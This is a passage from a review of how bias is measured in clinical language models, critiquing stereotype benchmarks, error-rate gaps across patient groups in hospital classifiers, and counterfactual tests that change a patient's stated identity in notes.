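| | Old people | 4.19 | −68.80 |
| Catheterisation | Women | 4.14 | −80.63 |
| | Men | 9.62 | −80.86 |
| Catheterisation | White people | 0.091 | −89.21 |
| | Black people | 0.025 | −87.82 |

The two measures give opposite results in all four comparisons. For heart disease, the raw scores favour women and young people, while the sentence scores favour men and old people. For catheterisation, the raw scores favour men and white people, while the sentence scores favour women and Black people. A researcher who used only one measure could report that the models share doctors' biases about the disease but not the procedure, or the reverse, depending on the measure chosen.

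Such a conflict can arise even if the model is perfectly consistent. Take "____ needs surgery", with these invented probabilities:

| | "she" | "he" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, with "surgery" hidden as well | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Pronoun, with "surgery" shown | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| "surgery", with the pronoun shown | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The raw score uses the second row and favours "she", while the sentence score uses the third row and favours "he". Both are correct. The model initially gives "she" three times the probability of "he", and the word "surgery" halves that ratio to 1.5. By Bayes' rule, dividing 1.5 by 3 gives the 0.5 in the third row. The raw score includes the difference in the words' initial probabilities, which the sentence score and the log probability bias score are designed to leave out. Kim and colleagues do not report how probable each word was before the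 model saw the illness, so readers can't check whether this explains their results.

There are other possible explanations. The raw scores are tiny. If they are probabilities, even the largest is below 0.01%, so the test compares words the model was very unlikely to put in the blank. The racial terms, such as "African American", have at least two pieces, and a single blank holds only one. Half the prompts deny the illness or the need for treatment, as in "____ does not have coronary artery disease", and the paper does not explain how it combined these with the others. Awkward wording also lowers the sentence scores, regardless of any bias, and "A junior has coronary artery disease" is awkward. The paper also doesn't name the model behind these figures. The sentence score is better in principle, but this case study is weak evidence for either side.

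### Stereotypes about patients

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain few items about medicine. Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024), in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, built two healthcare tests and ran them on 15 models, including PubMedBERT and BioGPT but not Bio_ClinicalBERT. This is a third study of bias in BioGPT, alongside those on its word vectors and on African stereotypes. They also tried to remove the biases they found.

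Their first test adapts the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), the version of WEAT that puts each word into a simple sentence, such as "This person is African American" or "This person has sickle cell anemia". For race, the test compares eight conditions that the medical literature describes as stereotypically linked to Black patients, such as hypertension, obesity and drug abuse, with eight others, such as leukaemia and scoliosis. One version represents the groups with names and another uses terms such as "Nigerian American" and "Polish American". The score is the average of the two effect sizes. The LGBTQ+ test works the same way, with a stereotyped list that includes HIV, "mentally ill" and "homeless". A positive effect size means the model's associations match the stereotype, and a negative one means they are the opposite of it.

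The second test imitates StereoSet. Xie and colleagues combined every group term with every condition in templates such as "A [group] patient has [condition]" and "A patient has [condition] because they are [group]". The score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, and the ideal score is 50.

The table shows three general models, each followed by its biomedical counterpart. BioBART is the biomedical version of BART, a general model that generates new text from an input text.

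| Model | Race, SEAT | LGBTQ+, SEAT | Race, sentences | LGBTQ+, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.167 | 0.188 | 69.13 | 73.65 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.777 | 0.417 | 82.32 | 77.74 |
| BART | −0.393 | 0.472 | 73.45 | 77.93 |
| BioBART | −0.577 | 0.496 | 83.65 | 84.65 |
| GPT-2 | −0.578 | −0.112 | 73.65 | 80.36 |
| BioGPT | −0.684 | −0.310 | 78.39 | 88.74 |

BioGPT's results contradict each other. On SEAT, it linked Black and LGBTQ+ people with the non-stereotypical conditions. On the sentence test, it preferred the stereotype 78% of the time for race and 89% for LGBTQ+ people, the highest LGBTQ+ score of all 15 models.

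The two tests also disagree across the full set of 15 models. Ranking the models from most to least stereotyped by each test's race scores gives two rankings with a correlation of −0.26. For LGBTQ+ bias, the correlation is 0.08. The rankings agree better if they use only the size of the SEAT scores and ignore their direction (0.66 for race and 0.46 for LGBTQ+ bias). But then a model that links Black people with leukaemia is rated as stereotyped as one that links them equally strongly with hypertension.

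Xie and colleagues suggest that training on specialised text amplifies stereotypes, since the biomedical models scored higher on the sentence test than their general counterparts. A simpler explanation is that the scores reflect how often conditions and groups are mentioned in the training text. The test can compare "The gay patient has HIV" with "The gay patient has appendicitis". HIV is heavily researched, so a model trained on PubMed may assign a higher probability to "has HIV" for any patient, gay or straight. The group terms are also uneven, because writers seldom mention that someone belongs to the majority, and phrases like "European American patient" or "gender-typical patient" rarely appear in training text. SEAT avoids the first problem by comparing each condition's closeness to the two groups, which largely cancels out how common the condition is overall.

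One could separate stereotypes from word frequency by running the same pairs of conditions with white or heterosexual patients and subtracting the results. Xie and colleagues ran a control for SEAT, using people born in the first and second halves of the month, and found no significant associations, but they describe no such control for the sentence test. BioGPT's 88.74 is therefore a reason to test the model further, but it does not show that the model associates HIV or mental illness more strongly with LGBTQ+ people than with other people.

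The SEAT results are not strong evidence either. Randomly dividing the conditions into two groups of eight typically gives an effect size of about 0.52, and none of the 15 models reaches twice that on race. The lists also mix stereotypes with facts. Sickle cell anaemia is more common in Black Americans, and a model that lacked this association would be a worse medical model. Hypertension counts as a stereotype in the race test but as a neutral condition in the LGBTQ+ test. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the associations may be medically necessary and leave it to medical professionals to decide which.

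### Problems with the test items

The original benchmarks also have flaws. Blodgett and colleagues checked random samples of 100 pairs for errors, ambiguities and unstated assumptions. Only 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank pairs and 3% of the CrowS-Pairs pairs had no problems, and none of StereoSet's next-sentence items passed. One of those items, supposedly about race, begins with a statement about liking "Norweigan salmon". Others compare groups of different kinds, such as lawyers and Black people, or change several things at once. Crowdworkers had been much more lenient when Nangia and colleagues asked them to check samples of both benchmarks, accepting 62% of the StereoSet pairs and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs ones.

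Better items would not fix the problems with scoring. Blodgett and colleagues point out that neither benchmark has a proper justification for treating 50% as unbiased, and that a trivial item counts as much as a vicious one. A model that slightly prefers the stereotype in every pair would score 100%, while one that strongly prefers it in a few pairs and slightly prefers the alternative in many others could score below 50%. Neither benchmark comes with a test of statistical significance. Such a test would have let Robinson see that a gap of 38 items is small.

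Two benchmarks with the same aim can rank models differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on BERT, some related models and versions that other researchers had tried to debias. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.325 and not significant (p = 0.174). It rose to 0.447 after they corrected faulty items, and to 0.667 after they also balanced the kinds of stereotype in each benchmark. StereoSet's gender items are mostly about personality, while CrowS-Pairs' are more often about behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. So some of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks cover different stereotypes. Tests of clinical models vary even more in content, since a score may concern software developers, heart disease or HIV.

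### From benchmark scores to real tasks

Benchmark scores would still be useful if they predicted how fairly a model treats patients after fine-tuning. Nadeem and colleagues sensibly tested models before fine-tuning, because afterwards it is hard to tell a bias in the pretrained model from one in the task's training data. But because the task's data can add its own bias, the benchmark score may predict little. If a hospital's labels under-diagnose women, even a model with a perfect stereotype score can learn that error.

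Research is mixed on whether intrinsic bias scores correlate with bias in applications. Some early negative findings came from comparing measures of different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* but took the words for the intrinsic test from the task itself. The intrinsic scores then had moderate to high correlations with gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or no correlation with bias in detecting hate speech. This work used older, static word embeddings, so it does not overturn the negative result that Cao and colleagues reported for contextual models.

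The choice of intrinsic test matters too. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with gender bias in the predictions, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined another intrinsic measure, which had seemed to predict bias on the same task very well when earlier researchers calculated it on the biographies themselves. When *Choose Your Lenses* calculated it on a different dataset, the relationship nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). This suggests that tests built from everyday sentences may not predict how a model will handle intensive-care notes.

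The link between intrinsic scores and bias in a model's outputs also depends on how people use the model. It seems weaker after fine-tuning than under prompting, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites evidence that it is also stronger when models write summaries. An intrinsic score may therefore be more informative about BioGPT as a text generator than about Bio_ClinicalBERT as a classifier, though nobody appears to have tested this for either model.

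These benchmarks can't support a ranking of clinical models from least to most biased. BioGPT shows a strong stereotypical bias on one of Xie and colleagues' tests and the opposite on the other. Reading Robinson's scale correctly changes Bio_ClinicalBERT's result from worse than BERT's to better. A hospital choosing between two encoders would learn more by fine-tuning both on its own task and comparing their errors for each group of patients.

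## Unequal error rates in predictions made from notes

Comparing a classifier's mistakes across groups of patients starts with four counts. An ill patient whom the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and one whom it overlooks is a false negative (FN). A well patient whom it flags is a false positive (FP), and one whom it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Three rates follow from these counts:

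share flagged = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Zhang and colleagues define the parity gap as the difference between two groups in the share flagged. The recall and specificity gaps are the corresponding differences in recall and specificity.

### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

Suppose groups A and B have 100 patients each, and 40 patients in A and 20 in B have pneumonia. The table gives invented results for two classifiers, one that has the same recall and specificity in both groups and one that flags the same number of patients in both.

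| | Equal recall, A | Equal recall, B | Equal parity, A | Equal parity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| Well patients flagged | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 12 of 80 |
| Share flagged | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The equal-parity classifier misses 13 of the 40 patients with pneumonia in group A and 2 of the 20 in group B. If only flagged patients are treated, about a third of group A's pneumonia patients go untreated, compared with a tenth of group B's.

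A better classifier would not remove the conflict, since even a perfect one would flag 40 people in A and 20 in B. If p is the share of a group that is ill, then

share flagged = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

When recall and specificity are the same in both groups, subtracting B's equation from A's gives

parity gap = (p in A − p in B) × (recall + specificity − 1)

For the equal-recall classifier, the parity gap is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The gap disappears only if the illness is equally common in both groups, or if recall and specificity add up to 1. In the second case, the classifier is useless because it flags ill and well patients at the same rate. A parity gap alone is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. Zhang and colleagues put most weight on recall because missing an ill patient is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

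### Fifty-seven predictions from one hospital

Zhang and colleagues measured all three gaps on 57 yes-or-no tasks, using the clinical BERT they had built from SciBERT. One task was to predict death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The other 56 came from 28 diagnosis labels, each predicted once from a set of notes that included the discharge summary and once from the first note alone. Twenty-five of the labels covered groups of illnesses, such as pneumonia and heart failure, and the other three covered any acute illness, any chronic illness and any illness at all.

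The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. A discharge summary usually names the diagnosis, so predicting the diagnosis from it is closer to looking it up. Tasks can be compared by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, which is 50% for guessing. For pneumonia, the AUC was 81.7% from the discharge summary and 70.7% from the first note. For a category of miscellaneous lung diseases, the AUC from the first note was only 55.7%, so close to guessing that a gap between groups means little.

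The procedure was the same for every task:

1. Cut the notes into pieces of at most 512 tokens and have BERT turn each piece into an embedding. BERT's own weights stayed frozen, so training on the task could not change the embeddings.
2. Add the patient's age and three scores of how severe the illness was at admission.
3. Train a small neural network to turn these numbers into a probability for each piece, then combine the highest and the average probability into one figure for the patient.
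4. Choose the cut-off that gives the best F1 score on a separate set of patients, and apply it to everyone. F1 balances recall against precision, which is the share of flagged patients who are really ill.

Zhang and colleagues used bootstrapping to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. They drew 1,000 random samples from the test patients, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap in each. They counted a gap as significant if the 95% confidence interval from these samples excluded zero.

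The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a significant recall gap. The last column applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

| Group | Tasks with a gap | Share favouring the group | Tasks left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (against women) | 13 | 62% | 6 |
| English speakers | 7 | 29% | 1 |
| White | 4 | 75% | 0 |
| Black | 5 | 20% | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0% | 7 |
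| Asian | 8 | 62% | 6 |
| Medicare | 33 | 85% | 35 |
| Medicaid | 20 | 20% | 19 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 7% | 12 |

With 57 tasks, about three gaps would look significant by chance. The counts of significant gaps for white and Black patients are barely above that. Chance findings are also more likely for race and insurance because Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most, and the largest of several differences is more likely than a single difference to be large by chance.

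The evidence of a disadvantage is stronger for Hispanic patients. All seven of their gaps went against them and remained significant after the correction. Both gaps that remained significant for Black patients also went against them. The language result does not fit the paper's general finding that recall favours the majority, because five of the seven gaps favoured patients who did not speak English, but the only language gap that remained significant favoured English speakers.

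The corrected figures contain mistakes. The correction can only remove significant results, so it cannot have raised the Medicare count from 33 to 35 unless the two counts used different tests. The paper also reports that 30% of the six remaining gender gaps favour men, but 30% of six is not a whole number, so the direction of those gaps is unknown.

The 57 tasks also overlap. They share many patients, and 28 labels appear twice, so one quirk of the test set could affect several results. The counts don't isolate the effect of BERT. Zhang and colleagues froze its weights to study its embeddings, but they also gave the classifier age and severity scores. They did not report the gaps for a classifier given age and severity scores alone, so the results don't show how much the embeddings added.

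### What a single cut-off does

Using one cut-off for everyone can create a recall gap even if a model's risk estimates are exactly right. As before, group A has 40 cases of pneumonia and group B has 20. In A, 60 patients have a 60% risk and 40 have a 10% risk. In B, 20 have a 60% risk and 80 have a 10% risk. The hospital flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
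| Ill patients flagged | 36 of 40 | 12 of 20 |
| Well patients flagged | 24 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The model makes the same prediction for any two patients with the same risk, yet it detects 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B. Group A, where illness is more common, has higher recall and lower specificity.

Zhang and colleagues' results for insurance follow this pattern closely. Medicare patients had higher recall in 28 of the 33 tasks with a significant recall gap, and lower specificity in 45 of the 48 with a significant specificity gap. Privately insured patients had lower recall in 14 of 15 and higher specificity in 39 of 40. Hispanic patients also had lower recall in all seven and higher specificity in all 20. Medicare patients are mostly over 65, and the classifier's inputs included age, so it probably gave them generally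 higher risk estimates. Comparing Medicare patients with privately insured patients of the same age would test this, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

The gender results look different, with men having higher recall in 8 of 13 tasks and higher specificity in 16 of 20. If men had both advantages on the same task, a change in the cut-off could not explain it, and the classifier would be better at telling ill patients from well ones among men than among women. The published counts do not show how often the two advantages coincided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make each illness harder to predict.

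A gap that comes from the cut-off still matters, because the classifier in the example misses 40% of the ill patients in B. A lower cut-off for B would find them, but the hospital would then flag people in B at 10% risk while ignoring people in A at the same risk. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a cheap blood test, but it is much harder to defend if the flag leads to a risky treatment or a programme with few places.

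### Age and insurance in a newer audit

Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, trained three clinical language models, ClinicalBERT, Clinical-Longformer and GatorTron, to predict diagnosis codes from the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. The table gives their results for ClinicalBERT. The pooled F1 score is a single score computed from every decision about every code.

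| Group | Share of data | Recall | Pooled F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48.7% | 41.8 | 56.0 | 92.7 |
| Women | 51.3% | 41.9 | 55.9 | 93.0 |
| Aged 18–29 | 7.5% | 18.3 | 38.2 | 93.9 |
| Aged 70–89 | 29.1% | 50.7 | 59.1 | 92.1 |
| White | 69.0% | 42.6 | 56.1 | 92.7 |
| Black | 14.7% | 42.6 | 56.5 | 93.0 |
| Hispanic | 5.2% | 39.0 | 56.2 | 93.4 |
| Asian | 3.2% | 36.1 | 53.5 | 92.9 |
| Medicare | 41.2% | 48.0 | 57.8 | 92.1 |
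| Medicaid | 7.8% | 34.9 | 51.6 | 92.9 |

Recall was nearly the same for men and women, 13 points higher for Medicare than for Medicaid patients, and 32 points higher for people in their seventies and eighties than for people under 30. But the AUC was slightly higher for the under-30s. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so the model was at least as good at ranking the right codes above the wrong ones for young patients. A shared cut-off and fewer diagnoses among young patients would produce lower recall without a lower AUC, although the AUC can also be high because many codes are easy to rule out in young patients.

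The recall figures probably exaggerate the gaps. The pooled F1 for the youngest group is 38.2, but the printed precision and recall are 29.4 and 18.3. An F1 score always lies between the precision and recall it is calculated from, so those two figures must be averaged differently, most likely by scoring each patient separately. Standard software assigns a recall of zero to any patient with no codes to find, even if the model correctly predicts none. Young patients seem the most likely to have no codes, since the model got the whole set of codes exactly right for 26% of them, compared with 4% of those aged 70 to 89. Pooled F1 avoids this problem, though it is only a rough substitute for recall. When measured by pooled F1, the gap between Medicare and Medicaid patients shrinks to six points, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients disappears.

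The mix of insurance types also explains some of the racial differences. GatorTron's recall was 47.7 for white patients and 43.3 for Hispanic patients. Among Medicare patients, it was 53.3 for both groups, and among Medicaid patients it was 40.9 and 40.5. A gap remained among patients with other kinds of insurance (43.2 and 38.7). Age may account for part of that gap, because the median Hispanic patient was about 11 years younger than the median white patient.

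Jones and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a group's size in the data and Clinical-Longformer's performance. Patients over 90 were only 3.3% of the data but had the highest recall. Recall was lower for groups whose diagnoses differed more from the overall average (a correlation of −0.79). That result may depend heavily on one group, since the diagnoses of patients under 30 were almost four times as far from the average as those of any other group.

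Error rates do not always favor older patients. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* tested the generative model Llama-3 on discharge summaries from an Australian hospital. The model identified 88% of the people under 52 who injected drugs, but only 54% of those aged 52 or over. The most common reason for a miss was that the model overlooked a record of past use, often because the notes worded it indirectly.

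### Missed opioid misuse

A study of an opioid-misuse classifier found a gap in error rates that a shared cut-off probably does not explain. The classifier is an older type of neural network, not a BERT model. Software first converts the notes into codes for medical concepts, with separate codes for "heroin abuse" and "history of heroin abuse", and the network reads those codes. Its developers trained it at one Chicago-area hospital, on a sample with extra high-risk patients.

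In *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tested the classifier on 56,227 stays at a second hospital, where nurses had screened patients with a questionnaire. The AUC was 0.99. After the researchers adjusted the scores for the lower rate of misuse at the new hospital, the classifier had a recall of 0.81, and 72% of the patients it flagged had misused opioids according to the questionnaire.

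These overall figures hid a racial difference. *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) examined 1,000 of the original records and 53,974 from the second hospital. The classifier missed 32% of Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of white ones. The Black patients it missed had higher estimated risks of death and readmission than the white patients it missed, and a higher estimated risk of death than the Black patients it found, so it was not just missing mild cases.

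In Afshar and colleagues' data, the questionnaire identified opioid misuse in 1.9% of stays by non-Hispanic Black patients and 0.8% of stays by non-Hispanic white patients. A shared cut-off tends to favour the group with more cases, so one would expect higher recall for Black patients. The notes may have described their drug use less clearly or less often, but the audit does not establish this. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the most influential terms for every group. Recalibrating the scores removed the gap with little change in other errors.

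### Errors in the labels

Recall can be measured accurately only if the record of who is ill is accurate. Afshar and colleagues checked the patient charts for 1,081 stays in which the classifier had flagged misuse and the questionnaire had not. In 533 of them (49.3%), the reviewer judged misuse at least probable. Many of the classifier's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct detections in patients who did not admit to drug use when a nurse asked.

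But the questionnaire and the reviewer used different definitions. The questionnaire asked about the past year, while the reviewer counted a history of misuse as probable misuse even if the patient was in remission. Since the review covered only cases where the questionnaire and the classifier disagreed, it could not find patients whom both had missed.

Zhang and colleagues treated billing codes as the correct diagnoses, which can completely hide a gap in recall. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 men and 100 women have heart disease, and doctors record it in 90 of the men and 60 of the women. A classifier that finds 80% of the recorded cases in each group, and none of the unrecorded ones, detects 72 men and 48 women. The measured recall gap is zero because the unrecorded cases aren't counted, although the true gap is 24 percentage points.

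The timing of a label can also be wrong. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the date of each patient's first diabetes code with the first mention of the diagnosis in the notes. The dates differed for about 25% of the diabetes patients at a private hospital and 44% of those in MIMIC-IV. A model that reads notes written after the diagnosis but before the code is detecting a known diagnosis rather than predicting one. If that delay is longer for some groups, the model's recall will look better for them.

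Some reported disparities reflect real differences between patients rather than model errors. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies, including one that used ClinicalBERT to extract seizure outcomes from notes. That study found little intrinsic bias in the model, but worse outcomes for patients with public insurance and those from poorer areas. If the model read everyone's notes equally well, these patients really did have worse outcomes, and a model that reported more equal outcomes would have hidden the difference.

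### Small groups and unstable gaps

The number of significant gaps depends on how many patients each group has. If a classifier finds 12 of 20 ill patients, its recall is 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.81. If it finds 300 of 500, the interval narrows to 0.56 to 0.64. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' patients had Medicare, so the study could detect much smaller gaps for them than for Black or Hispanic patients. The counts of 33 significant gaps for Medicare patients and five for Black patients therefore do not mean that the classifier treats insurance groups more unequally than racial groups.

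Chaturvedi and colleagues' results show that a large gap can be based on little data. They predicted diabetes with a system that uses embeddings from PubMedBERT (now called BioMedBERT), and matched test patients with and without diabetes on age, sex and race. Matching makes diabetes roughly equally common in each group, so differences in prevalence should not create a gap. Among 712 patients at the private hospital, recall was the same for men and women, eight percentage points higher for Black patients than for everyone else, and eight points lower for Hispanic patients than for non-Hispanic patients.

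In MIMIC-IV, recall for Asian patients was 37 points lower than for everyone else. But only 147 of the 291 test patients had diabetes. If about 3% of those 147 were Asian, as in Jones and colleagues' data, the gap amounts to one or two patients. The direction of the gender gap depended on the model. On the same patients, three of the systems Chaturvedi and colleagues compared had recall 12 to 20 points higher for women, and a fourth had recall 10 points higher for men.

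Other recent audits have even smaller groups. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* had one Asian and two Black participants in one of its test sets, and describes its analysis as exploratory. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* reports F1 scores of 1.00 for Black patients and for Medicaid patients, compared with 0.68 overall, probably because there were very few patients in either group.

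Training also introduces chance variation, which bootstrapping the test patients does not capture. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) repeatedly trained the same language model to detect abusive comments, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the gap in error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Freezing BERT's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did, leaves less room for this variation but does not eliminate it.

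Combining attributes such as race and sex makes the groups even smaller. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, rebuilt two published models, which do not appear to use notes. One predicts bleeding in people taking certain antidepressants, and the other predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gaps between combined groups were larger than the gaps by race or gender alone, but most were about the size expected if patients had been assigned to groups at random.

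A model can have similar error rates across groups and still make many errors in all of them. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 62,285 MIMIC-IV records, apparently without using the notes. The model missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in every racial group, with a difference of at most 3.4 points between groups.

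## Changing only the patient's stated identity

Unequal error rates are hard to interpret because real groups of patients differ. Women and men have different illnesses at different ages, and staff may describe them differently, so a recall gap could come from any of these differences. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing only the patient's stated identity in a note and checking whether the prediction changes.

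### One note, three patients

Van Aken and colleagues illustrate the method with a line in the style of an admission note: "58yo man presents with stomach pain and acute shortness of breath". Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model to predict diagnoses from such notes. The test then has four steps:

1. Make three copies of the note.
2. Leave one copy as it is. In another, change "man" to "woman" and every "he" to "she". In the last, describe the patient as transgender.
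3. Give each copy to the model and record the probability of each diagnosis.
4. Repeat this for every note in the test set, and average the probabilities for each group.

For each diagnosis, van Aken and colleagues then calculate

shift for a group = its average probability − the mean of the other groups' averages

If the averages for heart failure were 0.30 for men, 0.24 for women and 0.21 for transgender patients (invented figures), the shifts would be +0.075, −0.015 and −0.060. Each shift is the group's average minus the mean of the other two, so it depends on all three groups. If the transgender average were 0.30 instead, the shift for women would be −0.060, even though the predictions for women had not changed.

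The illness, age and writing style are the same in every copy of a note, so they cannot explain a difference between groups. The test also requires no record of who was really ill, so missed diagnoses and faulty billing codes do not affect it. It works for rare groups too, because the tester can rewrite every note in the test set to describe a transgender patient.

The usual standard for such tests is counterfactual fairness. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* defines a model as fair to a person if its output would be the same had the person belonged to another group, with all else equal. This standard is too strict for medicine, where age and sex are real risk factors. The test measures how sensitive a model is to stated identity, and someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether that sensitivity is justified.

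A model can also pass the test and still treat groups unequally. If it misses heart attacks in women because notes describe their symptoms differently, changing "woman" to "man" will not reveal this, since the symptoms stay the same. Some edits create impossible patients. Van Aken and colleagues altered every note in their test set, which presumably turned some men with prostate cancer into women. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of emergency triage, avoids this by leaving out pregnancy and complaints that involve sex-specific organs.

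### Nearly ten thousand notes

Van Aken and colleagues applied the method to 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes. They fine-tuned BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT on the same training notes, so differences between the models should come mostly from pretraining. The table gives the average predicted probability of death in hospital.

| Version of the notes | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
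| Female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |

Only BioBERT's average predicted probabilities of death are close to the actual rate in MIMIC-III, where 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. PubMedBERT's averages are nearly three times as high, so a hospital could not treat its probabilities as the actual risk of death for patients of any stated identity.

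Changing the patient's stated gender from male to female made little difference to predicted mortality, and the direction of the difference varied by model. PubMedBERT predicted a slightly higher risk for women, while CORe and BioBERT predicted a slightly higher risk for men. In the paper that introduced CORe, van Aken and colleagues had made the same edit by hand in 20 notes and found that predicted mortality was 5% higher for men on average. On the full test set, CORe's prediction for men was only 2.5% higher in relative terms (0.245 against 0.239).

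All three models predicted a lower risk when the note described the patient as transgender. Van Aken and colleagues think this is because most transgender patients in the training data were fairly young, and warn that the lower predictions could harm older transgender patients. But the training notes included only seven transgender patients, too few to learn anything reliable from. If a diagnosis affects 10% of patients, there is a 48% chance that none of seven random patients will have it. PubMedBERT nevertheless gave most diagnoses a lower probability when the note described the patient as transgender. The few exceptions included irregular heart rhythms and drug abuse.

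Mentioning any ethnicity, including "White", lowered the predicted risk of death. In PubMedBERT and CORe, the average drop was larger than the difference between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The models seem to have responded partly to the presence of any ethnic label. Most notes do not mention ethnicity, so adding it makes a note unusual. Patients whose notes did mention it may also have died less often, but van Aken and colleagues do not examine this.

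Predicted diagnoses varied more between groups. PubMedBERT assigned higher probabilities to hypertension and drug abuse in African American patients and to unspecified anaemia in Hispanic patients. CORe and, to a lesser extent, BioBERT gave many diagnoses a lower probability when the note said "African American". If doctors used such a model to flag risks they had missed, it would flag fewer for these patients.

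### Accuracy and sensitivity

Van Aken and colleagues stress that PubMedBERT, the most accurate of the three models, was also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. This is true for diagnoses, but CORe's mortality predictions varied more. Its averages for the three gender groups spanned 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for PubMedBERT and 0.4 for BioBERT. PubMedBERT was also only slightly more accurate than CORe on diagnoses, with an AUC of 83.75% against 83.54%. Three models are too few to show that more accurate models are generally more sensitive.

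Low sensitivity can also be a bad sign. When van Aken and colleagues changed the patient's age, BioBERT's mortality prediction hardly moved until they replaced the number with the label MIMIC-III uses for patients over 90. A model that gives a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old the same risk of dying is missing an important risk factor. CORe's predictions followed the real death rates by age most closely, but they also reproduced random peaks and troughs in those rates. For irregular heart rhythms, the models predicted a higher risk at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they treat ages as separate words rather than points on a scale.

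The gender differences in the training data were about ten times larger than the shifts in the models' predictions, probably in part because the test did not change the patient's history or symptoms. Chronic ischaemic heart disease, for instance, was clearly more common in men's records, but the models' predictions reflected this only slightly when the stated gender changed.

Individual predictions can change a lot while their average stays the same. If rewriting male patients as female raised the predicted risk by five percentage points in half of the notes and lowered it by five in the other half, the average would not change. Van Aken and colleagues report only averages, so their results do not show how many patients would get a noticeably different prediction.

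### Exam questions with irrelevant details

Counting changed answers can reveal differences that an average hides. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Two medical experts confirmed that the right answers did not depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Shaier and colleagues made each question neutral ("A 23-year-old patient"), then added details such as "Black", "female" or "bisexual" and counted how many answers changed.

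Shaier and colleagues tested two systems, BioLinkBERT and QA-GNN. BioLinkBERT is related to PubMedBERT but also learned from the citation links between papers. QA-GNN combines a biomedical language model with a graph of about 10,000 medical concepts and the relations between them. They expected the graph to make QA-GNN less sensitive to a patient's stated identity because the graph contains nothing about demographics.

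| Detail added | Answers changed, BioLinkBERT | Answers changed, QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 6% | 6% |
| Female | 6% | 7% |
| White | 6% | 6% |
| Black | 7% | 7% |
| African American | 8% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 6% |
| Asian | 11% | 6% |
| Heterosexual | 6% | 9% |
| Bisexual | 6% | 7% |
| Homosexual | 14% | 15% |
| None, but "person" instead of "patient" | 2% | 2% |

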